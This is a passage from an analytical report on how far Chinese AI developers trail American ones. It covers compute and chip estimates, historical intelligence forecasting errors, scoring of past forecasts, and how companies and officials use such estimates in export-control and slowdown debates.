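It is also possible to check whether money is the main limit. Liang said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, even if it spent all its new funding on compute. He put those models at about 800 billion active parameters, a number the American companies have not confirmed. On 35 trillion tokens, such a model would need:

6 × 800 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

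At 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, the 50 billion yuan from the first round would buy about 67,000 chips. Running at a third of peak speed, they could finish the training in about three months. This estimate leaves out buildings, power and experiments, and a model this large might well need more data. Liang could therefore be right about the whole programme. But the money would probably cover the chips for one such run, if anyone could supply them. An order of that size would push prices up further, and Beijing limits imports, so chips are now probably a tighter limit for DeepSeek than money.

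Moonshot's record in 2024, however, suggests that its slow start was partly a choice. It raised more than $1.3 billion that year, according to Caixin (2026). At the rate DeepSeek reported for V3, the 10²⁶ FLOP run that Yang had forecast would have cost about $170 million in chip rental, if Moonshot could have found a large enough cluster. Moonshot instead put a lot of effort into winning users for its chatbot. It cut its advertising, abandoned a model called K1 and concentrated on K2 only after DeepSeek's success in early 2025.

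Comparing Chinese companies helps separate the two explanations, export controls and company priorities, because the companies all face the same controls. Alibaba has far more money and chips than Moonshot, yet the best estimate of training compute is lower for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max than for Moonshot's K3. If Alibaba's next flagship also uses less compute than Moonshot's, Alibaba's priorities will be a more likely explanation than export controls. The comparison is only suggestive so far, because K3 came out ten months later and its token count is a guess.

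DeepSeek's next large model will be a better test, since the company now has far more money than when it trained V4. If training compute rises several-fold, a lack of capital was probably limiting it before. If it barely rises, DeepSeek must either be short of chips or have chosen to use them elsewhere. How it divides its Nvidia chips between training and inference would show which explanation is right.

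## Why do analysts disagree, and how good is their record?

Analysts of Chinese AI often disagree because they are answering different questions or counting in different units, which more data would not fix. They also disagree about hidden quantities, such as Huawei's output, where more data would help, and about how much compute improves AI, which will take years to test. Their forecasts have underestimated China more often than they have overestimated it. Older Western estimates of German and Soviet weapons were badly wrong, some too high and others too low.

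### Four sources of disagreement

Some analysts appear to disagree because they are answering different questions. In December 2026, Raschka put the best Chinese open-weight model three months behind, while scaling01 had forecast in July that Chinese developers would need 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Both could be right, because Raschka measured the gap looking backward and scaling01 measured it looking forward.

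Units cause similar confusion. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim writes that Huawei obtained about 3 million dies from TSMC, which he equates with about 1 million H100s. Huawei's 910C uses two dies, so the same dies could be counted as 1.5 million chips. Heim adds that the dies far outnumber even the highest estimates of smuggled chips, but this compares parts of weak chips with whole chips that are mostly stronger. By his conversion, counting both in H100 equivalents would shrink the ratio by about two-thirds.

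Other disagreements are about facts that somebody knows but analysts have to estimate, such as how many Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024, which its shipping records would settle. In July 2025 Epoch AI cited reports that Huawei had made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024. Two months later Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends that year, most of them 910Bs. The second figure includes other Ascend models, but it still implies more than 250,000 910Bs.

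They would not settle what a shortage of chips limits. Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A country with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many products or sell them as widely. On this view, a shortage of compute mostly limits how many people can use Chinese AI and how many companies can compete at the frontier. But the "Secret Sauce" study found that compute explains most of the differences among frontier models, which suggests that a shortage should also hold back the best Chinese model. The two views could converge, since Heim thinks export controls may constrain China more as training clusters grow. The way to test them is to see whether Chinese models fall behind when the compute gap widens, but distillation will make the result hard to interpret.

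### The German and Soviet atomic bombs

Intelligence agencies have long had to judge a secretive rival's technology from indirect evidence. One of their best-known errors is mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and plans as they do. It contributed to an overestimate of Germany's atomic bomb programme and an underestimate of the Soviet one.

Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, warned in June 1942 that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, finds that Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans were as far along as the Americans. German scientists saw the same possibilities, but they expected a bomb to be harder to build than American scientists did, and Germany stopped giving it priority about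 when the United States decided to build one.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb programme was making no real progress. It could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of the industrial plants needed to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that this was "indirect and negative evidence" and that he could not accept it as final. In November 1944, an Allied team that had examined captured laboratories and documents in Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb.

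Groves had a point, because a lack of evidence can mean either that a programme is secret or that it doesn't exist. But someone who demands complete certainty can fear a programme indefinitely. It is better to ask what traces a programme would have to leave and whether anyone has looked for them. The British did this with industrial plants, and Cottier and Bye did it when they searched satellite images for the cooling equipment of giant Chinese data centres.

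According to the Arms Control Association, a US commission found that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts had presumed the country was hiding banned weapons and so dismissed evidence that it had none. Analysts who suspect that China is hiding large clusters in aluminium smelters could make the same mistake if they treat a failure to find any as proof of good concealment.

In the Soviet case, analysts took a lack of evidence for a bomb as a sign that there was none. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts from October 1946, when the CIA's predecessor office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* called mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest remotely possible date. Analysts repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union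 tested its first bomb five days later. They issued the same forecast again three days before President Truman announced the test, according to the National Security Archive.

The analysts had based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on the American project. They did not allow enough for Soviet spying, captured German scientists, or the fact that the Soviets already knew a bomb would work. They also believed that a uranium shortage and Western export controls were holding the programme back. Their figures for Soviet uranium came from prewar geological surveys, and they had no direct evidence of the deposits the Soviets were already mining in the Urals.

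The analysts had good evidence that the figures were too low. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union each month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for calcium that pure was producing uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium. In June 1947 the analysts noted that the shipments pointed to two large reactors, but concluded that the Soviets couldn't have enough ore to supply the reactors, when they should have questioned their ore estimate.

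### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the 1950s, American analysts repeatedly overestimated how many long-range weapons the Soviet Union would build. They knew roughly what Soviet factories could produce and inferred too much about what Soviet leaders wanted.

The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes how this began with bombers. At an air display in Moscow in 1955, apparently the same ten Bison heavy bombers flew past in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, and analysts assumed the total could be as high as 40. A new turboprop bomber, the Bear, appeared the same year. Analysts expected the Soviet Union to follow the United States in building a large fleet of heavy jet bombers, so they took the displays as a sign of a crash programme.

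Forecasts of the Soviet heavy bomber force soon proved too high. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* put the number in service at 65 to 85, below the roughly 220 projected for mid-1957. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a note from the president's son to a senior White House aide, compared the next two annual estimates. In 1957 the agencies expected 400–600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960, but a year later they expected 100–200. The Soviet leadership was less interested in heavy bombers than the analysts assumed, and the country built fewer than 100 Bison bombers in all.

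Soviet leaders preferred intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and analysts overestimated those by even more. In early 1960 the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140–200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The board acknowledged that the forecast depended on its judgment of Soviet goals. It had calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need for various purposes and assumed it would build roughly enough for a substantial deterrent and a pre-emptive attack.

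The board considered the possibility of a Soviet crash programme of 400–500 missiles but rejected it because it saw no sign of one. Air Force intelligence disagreed about Soviet aims. It thought Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and forecast 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963, while the board expected 350–450. It also rated the Soviet missile's reliability, accuracy and warhead more highly than the majority did. But the agencies generally agreed that the Soviet Union had the technology and industry to build the 385 missiles on launchers that the Air Force expected by mid-1962, so much of the dispute was about intent.

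New evidence, mainly photographs from the first American reconnaissance satellites, then lowered the estimates. In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, another joint estimate by the agencies, put the Soviet force at 10–25 launchers. The Air Force still estimated about 50. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the Soviets had four, which makes the forecast of 140–200 at least 35 times the actual figure.

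The new evidence also explained the error. Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. They had also built 250–300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe, and the earlier American estimate of those was about right. The agencies dealt sensibly with missing evidence in the September estimate. They judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the likely deployment areas, and the upper end of their range allowed for a few missed sites.

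Worst-case planning added to the confusion in the public debate. A defence planner may reasonably want to know the most missiles a rival could build, but that number is not a forecast. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes how estimates of what the Soviet Union could deploy became a belief about what it would deploy. The Defense Department gave Congress the maximum number until January 1960, when it began giving the probable one. An analyst of Chinese AI can make the same mistake by adding up the chips China could obtain and assuming one developer will use them all for a single training run.

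| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Attacks possible in 1943 | No bomb | Too high |
| Soviet bomb | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 | Nearly four years too late |
| Soviet heavy bombers in 1960 | 400–600, including tankers | About 135, by a later US estimate | Three to four times too high |
| Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 | 140–200 | Four | 35 to 50 times too high |

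These cases are famous because the forecasts were badly wrong, so they don't show how often intelligence estimates fail. They do show that analysts can't safely correct for past mistakes by always adjusting in one direction. An analyst who learned from the Soviet atomic bomb to assume faster progress would have made worse forecasts about Soviet bombers and missiles.

### Scoring forecasts about Chinese AI

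Forecasts about Chinese AI are harder to score because many don't specify a measure and some of the outcomes are estimates. The title of Kevin Xu's 2024 newsletter article, *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026*, is one of the clearest forecasts on timing. The table compares it with other forecasts from 2023 to 2025.

| Forecast or claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025: China is years behind | Models trailed by seven months on average; chips and the size of training runs were years behind | Wrong for models, right for chips |
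| CNAS, 2023: smuggling will grow | Estimates for 2025 are two to three times those for 2024 | Right about the direction |
| Xu, October 2024: the gap will widen in 2026 | Most measures show a stable or smaller gap between models | Probably wrong for models |
| Heim, April 2025: Chinese models will likely match American ones that year | Close on user ratings, months behind on Epoch AI's index | Depends on the measure |
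| Press reports, 2025: Huawei aims to make 400,000 Ascends that year | About 800,000, by Epoch AI's estimate | Half the likely number |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025: memory for 250,000–300,000 Ascends in 2026 without smuggling | Epoch AI projects 1.5 million | Too low, but its condition did not hold |

The claim that China was years behind was more accurate about training compute than about capability. After the 2022 export controls, some commentators argued that China didn't have the compute for large training runs. That proved surprisingly accurate if "large" means the size of GPT-4's. On the available estimates, no Chinese language model clearly reached that level of training compute until Kimi K3 in July 2026, more than three years after GPT-4. But the longest lag in capability that Epoch AI found between 2023 and 2025 was 14 months, so judging Chinese models by the size of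 their training runs would have greatly underestimated them.

Heim forecast that "China will likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year". The most favourable evidence for this comes from Arena, which ranks models by which answers users prefer. Futurism quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, two months before the forecast. In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7%, and the lead had stayed in single digits over the past year. Rogelberg (2026) based the headline *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* on these figures.

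On the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, Chinese models were still months behind at the end of 2025. The index is the better test of Heim's claim because it includes harder tasks, whereas users who ask easy questions may not notice a difference in ability. So Heim's forecast was too optimistic about Chinese models, though much more accurate than the claim that they were years behind. Heim also expected the United States to keep a large lead in total compute, and it has.

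Xu's forecast can't be fully judged until the year ends, but the evidence so far is mostly against it. In August, Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported a Bloomberg analysis that found the American lead narrowing. In December, UK AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had stayed about the same since July. Xu's title doesn't specify whether he meant models or computing power, and his subtitle gives Nvidia's Blackwell chips as the cause. Current predictions that the gap will widen in 2027 also rely heavily on China's chip shortage. Xu's apparent miss is a reason to be less confident in them, although the new rule on overseas rentals gives them a basis that his forecast lacked.

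CNAS was right to expect more smuggling. But ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates of the increase both depend on large cases that became known later, so the size of the increase is much less certain than its direction.

The forecasts of Huawei's output resemble the Soviet uranium estimates. Patel and colleagues identified a real bottleneck, high-bandwidth memory. They concluded that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign memory, and that its output would fall without smuggling. But Huawei got around the bottleneck by using leftover foreign memory and a slower kind of memory.

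Their forecast for 2025 nearly matches Epoch AI's later figure, but Epoch AI relies partly on other analysts' estimates, so the match may not be independent confirmation. Outsiders cannot properly check these forecasts until Huawei publishes its sales.

Some forecasts have overestimated China. Yang Zhilin, for example, expected that Moonshot could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP within a year of early 2024. In July 2025 Epoch AI calculated that if Chinese chips kept improving at the same rate, they could match Western ones in memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory) as early as the next generation. By Cunningham's comparison, it still takes about two of Huawei's 950DTs to match one Nvidia GB300. Epoch AI had doubted that the trend would continue, because of export controls on memory. Its main forecast, that China would stay at least one hardware generation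 behind for the next few years, has held so far.

A forecast is much easier to check if it names a measure, a threshold and a date, as scaling01's does. scaling01 predicts that Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in about March 2027, with a 90% interval from late December 2026 to June 2027. scaling01 will have underestimated Chinese progress if a Chinese model reaches that score before the interval begins, and overestimated it if none has by July 2027.

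## How are assessments of China's progress used in policy arguments?

People use the same evidence about Chinese AI to argue for opposite policies. Some see that Chinese models are only months behind and conclude that the United States should tighten export controls, while others conclude that the controls have failed. They usually disagree about how much a lead matters or what export controls do, and estimates of Chinese progress don't settle either question.

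Commentators drew very different conclusions from the Megaspeed affair. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 and returned 11 days later. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) cites the affair as a reason to speed up American development. *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* (Mueller) complains that the scandal pushed aside the question of whether export controls are wise at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to know who at Nvidia had overseen compliance with the controls. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) called the controversy a pretext for tightening them.

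### Racing China to AGI

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission to study the security effects of trade with China. In November 2024 the commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to achieve AGI before China does, according to GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*. The recommendation needs at least four premises:

1. AGI is possible soon enough to justify a crash programme.
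2. Whoever builds it first gains an advantage that the other side can't quickly undo.
3. China is trying to build it and could get there first.
4. A government programme would be faster than American companies alone.

Only the third premise is about China, and there is no public evidence of a Chinese crash programme. The argument depends more on the second. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that a similar belief led to the export controls of October 2022, because officials who thought AGI would be a strategic weapon wanted to help American companies and slow Chinese ones. So far, followers have caught up with each advance within months, which makes being first less valuable. That could change if AI begins to build its own successors, and Rhodium Group calls this the fundamental question in the debate over controls.

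OpenAI has cited Chinese competition when asking for specific policies. In early 2025 it claimed that China was "determined to overtake us by 2030", as ChinaTalk noted. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in The Wire China that American AI companies used the race to argue for new energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. Otherwise, OpenAI said, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

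The copyright argument assumes that Chinese developers can train freely on copyrighted material and that American developers would fall behind without it. Testing the second assumption requires evidence of how much worse models get without that material, which estimates of Chinese progress cannot provide. All three requests would help OpenAI even if China were years behind.

Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later responded favourably to a call for slower development. The measured gap with China had not grown enough to explain the change. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that President Trump still rejected a slowdown, partly because he sees AI leadership as a contest with China.

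The American lead can also be an argument for regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and guesses that the rules safety advocates want would affect the race by 1–2%. That would leave an advantage of about 9.8 to one, or at least eight to one if the effect were ten times larger. The argument is weaker for individual companies, since Parrack put a leading American developer's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one.

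### Slowing China so that America can slow down

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes the company's case for tighter controls. It argues that Chinese developers have the talent to compete but lack compute, and stay close by using smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. It says closing those routes could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The paper also argues for controls on safety grounds, because in a close race companies would skip tests to release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate.

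Anthropic's chief executive went further that September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted American companies to slow down too. With the passages on China quoted by Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI is improving faster than developers are learning to control it, so extra time would reduce the danger.
2. A Chinese lead would be dangerous, because Chinese projects would run the same risks and might let Beijing dominate democracies militarily.
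3. American companies can therefore slow down only by as much as they lead.
4. Stricter controls would slow China and widen the lead.

Amodei concludes that the United States should slow its own AI development and tighten its controls on China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access.

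The third premise treats the capability gap as time available for reducing risk. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the current lead is shorter than that. Most estimates from 2026 are backward-looking and put the lead at three to eight months. Even scaling01's forecast, which fits the question better because it looks ahead, was only 9 to 11 months. Amodei's plan therefore depends on the fourth premise, that controls can widen the lead.

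Bauschard objects that Amodei never defines a lead. China could have more AI in its factories while America has the best model, and a country with a top-scoring model still needs minerals, factories and engineers to build drones. This is a fair criticism of Amodei's military claim. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of fearing uncontrollable AI in general while assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing. This second criticism is less fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities.

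A harder problem is that Amodei also wants China's cooperation. His third step, restated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. But Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They would threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries. Export controls could then be part of the bargaining, whereas Amodei wants to keep them while the two sides talk.

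### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Nvidia also argues from Chinese progress, but concludes that the United States should sell China more chips. In a 2025 interview quoted in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Jensen Huang said that without Nvidia, Chinese companies would "obviously have their own alternatives". He valued the Chinese market at $50 billion that year. He maintained this position in written remarks to Congress in December 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that he also warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market.

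The argument for selling Nvidia chips to China assumes that these sales would replace Huawei's, that customers who build on Nvidia's software would stay with it, and that their dependence would give Washington influence. If all three assumptions hold, the sales would slow China's move toward self-reliance and protect American leadership.

Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before the controls. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, sides with Huang on controls, but he supports Anthropic's reply when he notes that Beijing has been steering companies away from Nvidia and launched a $47 billion chip fund in 2024. If Beijing wants to replace Nvidia whatever Washington does, lifting the controls won't restore much dependence on Nvidia.

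The H200 licences of 2026 partly tested the idea that access to US chips would by itself make China give up on self-reliance, and Beijing's limits on imports count against it. Export controls may still speed up the move to self-reliance, because Chinese companies clearly wanted more Nvidia chips and might have bought fewer from Huawei if they could have got more from Nvidia.

CFR's *Why Huawei Can't Catch Nvidia and U.S. Export Controls Should Remain* uses Huawei's output to argue for the opposite conclusion from the one Nvidia reached. Its estimate is robust, since CFR calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's computing power. But CFR also called Huawei "evidence that the controls are working", and that claim requires a comparison with a China that had faced no controls.

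Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and later joined Anthropic, asked for that comparison in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, arguing that China would be much closer if it had talent, energy and chips. This is plausible, but nobody can observe it. His interviewer, ChinaTalk's host Jordan Schneider, agreed with him, so readers of ChinaTalk's compute estimates should know that its host favours the export controls. However, ChinaTalk has also judged that the Chinese government isn't racing to AGI, which doesn't help the case for the controls.

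CFR's recommendation seems to have influenced its reading of Beijing's motives. In December 2025 it said China's refusal to import H20s was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Beijing's later reluctance to import the H200, a better chip, makes that explanation less likely. CFR also illustrated the danger by assuming exports of 3 million H200s in 2026, far more than Nvidia's accounts suggest it sold.

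### The case for restraint and cooperation

Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue from the premise that China's leaders have not made AGI a national goal. They add that Beijing is taking AI safety more seriously, citing work on a national AI law and a government-backed safety association that Chinese experts launched in February 2025. They conclude that cooperation is possible and that the United States should pursue it.

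Cooperation doesn't require the first premise. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while competing to build them. The Center for American Progress likewise called for the two governments to discuss the speed of AI development despite what it described as fierce competition and a lack of trust.

The first premise matters more to an argument for a unilateral American slowdown, but it is not enough to support one. DeepSeek and Moonshot can keep advancing whether or not the Chinese government has set AGI as a goal, so a slowdown would still use up the American lead. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh make a stronger point when they argue that American companies race each other and cite China when they lobby against regulation.

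### Chinese claims for different audiences

Huawei has a commercial reason to say that American controls have failed. In August 2025 Tao Jingwen, a Huawei board member, told a business festival that China "should be able to largely overcome" the limits on compute, and that Chinese models were no longer behind American ones. Geopolitechs left "should be able to" out of its headline. In the same speech Tao offered Huawei's cloud to small companies and local governments that find AI expensive. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output don't support Tao's claim about compute.

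DeepSeek publicly put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, but Liang reportedly told investors the gap was 12 to 18 months. A small gap attracts customers, while a large one caused by a lack of chips gives investors a reason to fund DeepSeek. The two figures may also measure different things, such as benchmark scores and the ability to train the next generation of models.

Chinese state media often repeat Nvidia's argument. Experts quoted in Global Times said American pressure could speed the shift to domestic chips. But Beijing wants that shift, so officials would have some reason to welcome the controls if they fully believed the argument.

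Anthropic treats Chinese statements about export controls selectively. It takes executives' complaints about chip shortages as proof that the controls work, but dismisses officials who call the controls futile as "likely angling to influence US policymakers", even though executives who want chips have an interest too. The high prices Chinese buyers pay for restricted servers are better evidence of a shortage than either group's statements.

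### What an interest can and can't tell a reader

A stake in the policy outcome is a reason to check someone's claim about China's AI progress, but it doesn't make the claim false, and the people with the most to gain often also have the best information.

| Assessor | Interest | Claim that would help | Reason not to dismiss its evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Selling chips | Controls strengthen Huawei | It must report its sales accurately to investors |
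| Anthropic | Selling models | Chinese rivals depend on American chips and models | It can see attempts to distil Claude, and pacing would restrict it too |
| Huawei | Selling chips and cloud services | Controls have failed | Customers can test its chips |
| DeepSeek | Winning customers and raising funds | A small gap for customers, a large one for investors | It publishes weights that outsiders can test |
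| CFR, Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Settled policy views | Controls work; China is open to cooperation | They have no chips or models to sell |

Amodei's critics point to his commercial position. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei proposed the slowdown. An expert in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) made a similar accusation. According to Hsiao's *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (2026), Huang has suggested that alarm about AI cyberattacks also serves as a sales pitch. Huang has a commercial interest too, because a slowdown might make the chips he sells less urgent. These arguments about motive don't show whether controls would widen the lead.

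The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and runs the export controls, could benefit from either a weak or a strong Chinese result. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and NIST describes the centre as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". He was able to claim DeepSeek's weak result as a success, but a strong one would have helped officials who wanted tighter controls.

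The department's interest is more likely to affect which tests CAISI chooses than how models score on them. For example, CAISI counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, a test on which American models were unlikely to do worse than Chinese ones. But CAISI has also published results that don't suit the department. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models were more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on most of the benchmarks it compared.

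Officials and companies can use the same evaluation to support different arguments. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, while American models complied with 8%. Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance. Anthropic cited both figures to argue that a close race with China would be unsafe.

### Can belief in a race create one?

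A false belief that a rival is racing can become true. If Washington thinks Beijing is racing to AGI, it may support its own developers and cut off China's chip supply. Beijing may then conclude that AGI must be decisive and that Washington means to keep it from China. If Beijing responds with a crash programme, Washington's original belief will look correct.

The 1960 US presidential campaign shows how politically useful the belief that a rival is pulling ahead can be. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was gaining a lead in missiles. President Eisenhower had secret intelligence that made him doubt it, but he would not reveal his sources. Kennedy won narrowly, and within weeks of his inauguration his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in 1967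 that better information about Soviet plans would have let the country build a smaller arsenal, and that each side's build-up had driven the other's.

There is good evidence that belief in a race affects American AI policy. Trump's reason for rejecting a slowdown is the clearest example. GovAI notes that companies announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, two months after the commission's recommendation, but the timing doesn't show that the recommendation led to the project.

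Evidence that China is responding to the US is strongest for chips. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014, before the US export controls, so the controls didn't start its drive for self-reliance, though the fund's $47 billion round followed them. Among companies, DeepSeek's fundraising may have been a response to Anthropic's Mythos. The government's response on AGI has been much weaker, despite years of American talk about a race. A spiral may therefore have begun in chips, and perhaps among companies, but there is little sign of one between state AGI programmes.

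A large American lead could provoke China in other ways. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic instead expects that an overwhelming lead would deter aggression and make Beijing more willing to negotiate. There is no direct evidence for either prediction, because nobody has observed an AI lead of that size.

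### A method for reading such claims

Three checks help when an estimate of Chinese progress comes with a policy attached:

1. Separate the estimate from the recommendation, and find the premises that connect them.
2. Ask whether the author would recommend the same thing if the estimate were the opposite. If so, the estimate isn't the real reason. The policy may still be right, but it needs another argument.
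3. Check whether the author has published findings against their own interest.

Take Anthropic's claim that tighter policy could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper shows no calculation for the range, but figures from elsewhere allow a rough check. The measured gap is three to eight months. Doubling China's compute deficit might add two and a half to five, and ending distillation another three to six:

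low case: 3 + 2.5 + 3 = 8.5 months

high case: 8 + 5 + 6 = 19 months

This assumes that the effects simply add up and that enforcement works. A 12-month lead is then plausible, while 24 months looks too optimistic.

Anthropic's recommendation does badly on the second check, because the company would apparently favour tighter controls whether China was gaining or losing ground. In May it said the compute gap appeared to be widening, which it said showed that controls worked. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic wanted tighter controls because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. Both statements can be true, since the first is about chips and the second is about models. Anthropic's real reasons are that compute determines capability and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, so those are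 the claims to examine.

On the third check, Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute counts in its favour because it hurt the company competitively. The paper also acknowledges that Chinese models have stayed close despite the controls, but attributes this to loopholes.

Nvidia claims that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. Supporting that claim would require an estimate of how many chips China would make with and without the controls, but Huang's $50 billion figure covers only how much Nvidia might sell. Nvidia could also make the same recommendation whether Huawei is strong or weak. If Huawei is strong, Nvidia can say that controls have failed, and if Huawei is weak, that China can still be kept dependent on American chips. Nvidia's accounts do contain a finding against its interest, which is that H200 sales to China stayed small even after Washington licensed them. Those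 figures are more reliable than Huang's forecasts, and they weaken his argument that Washington's permission is enough to keep China buying.
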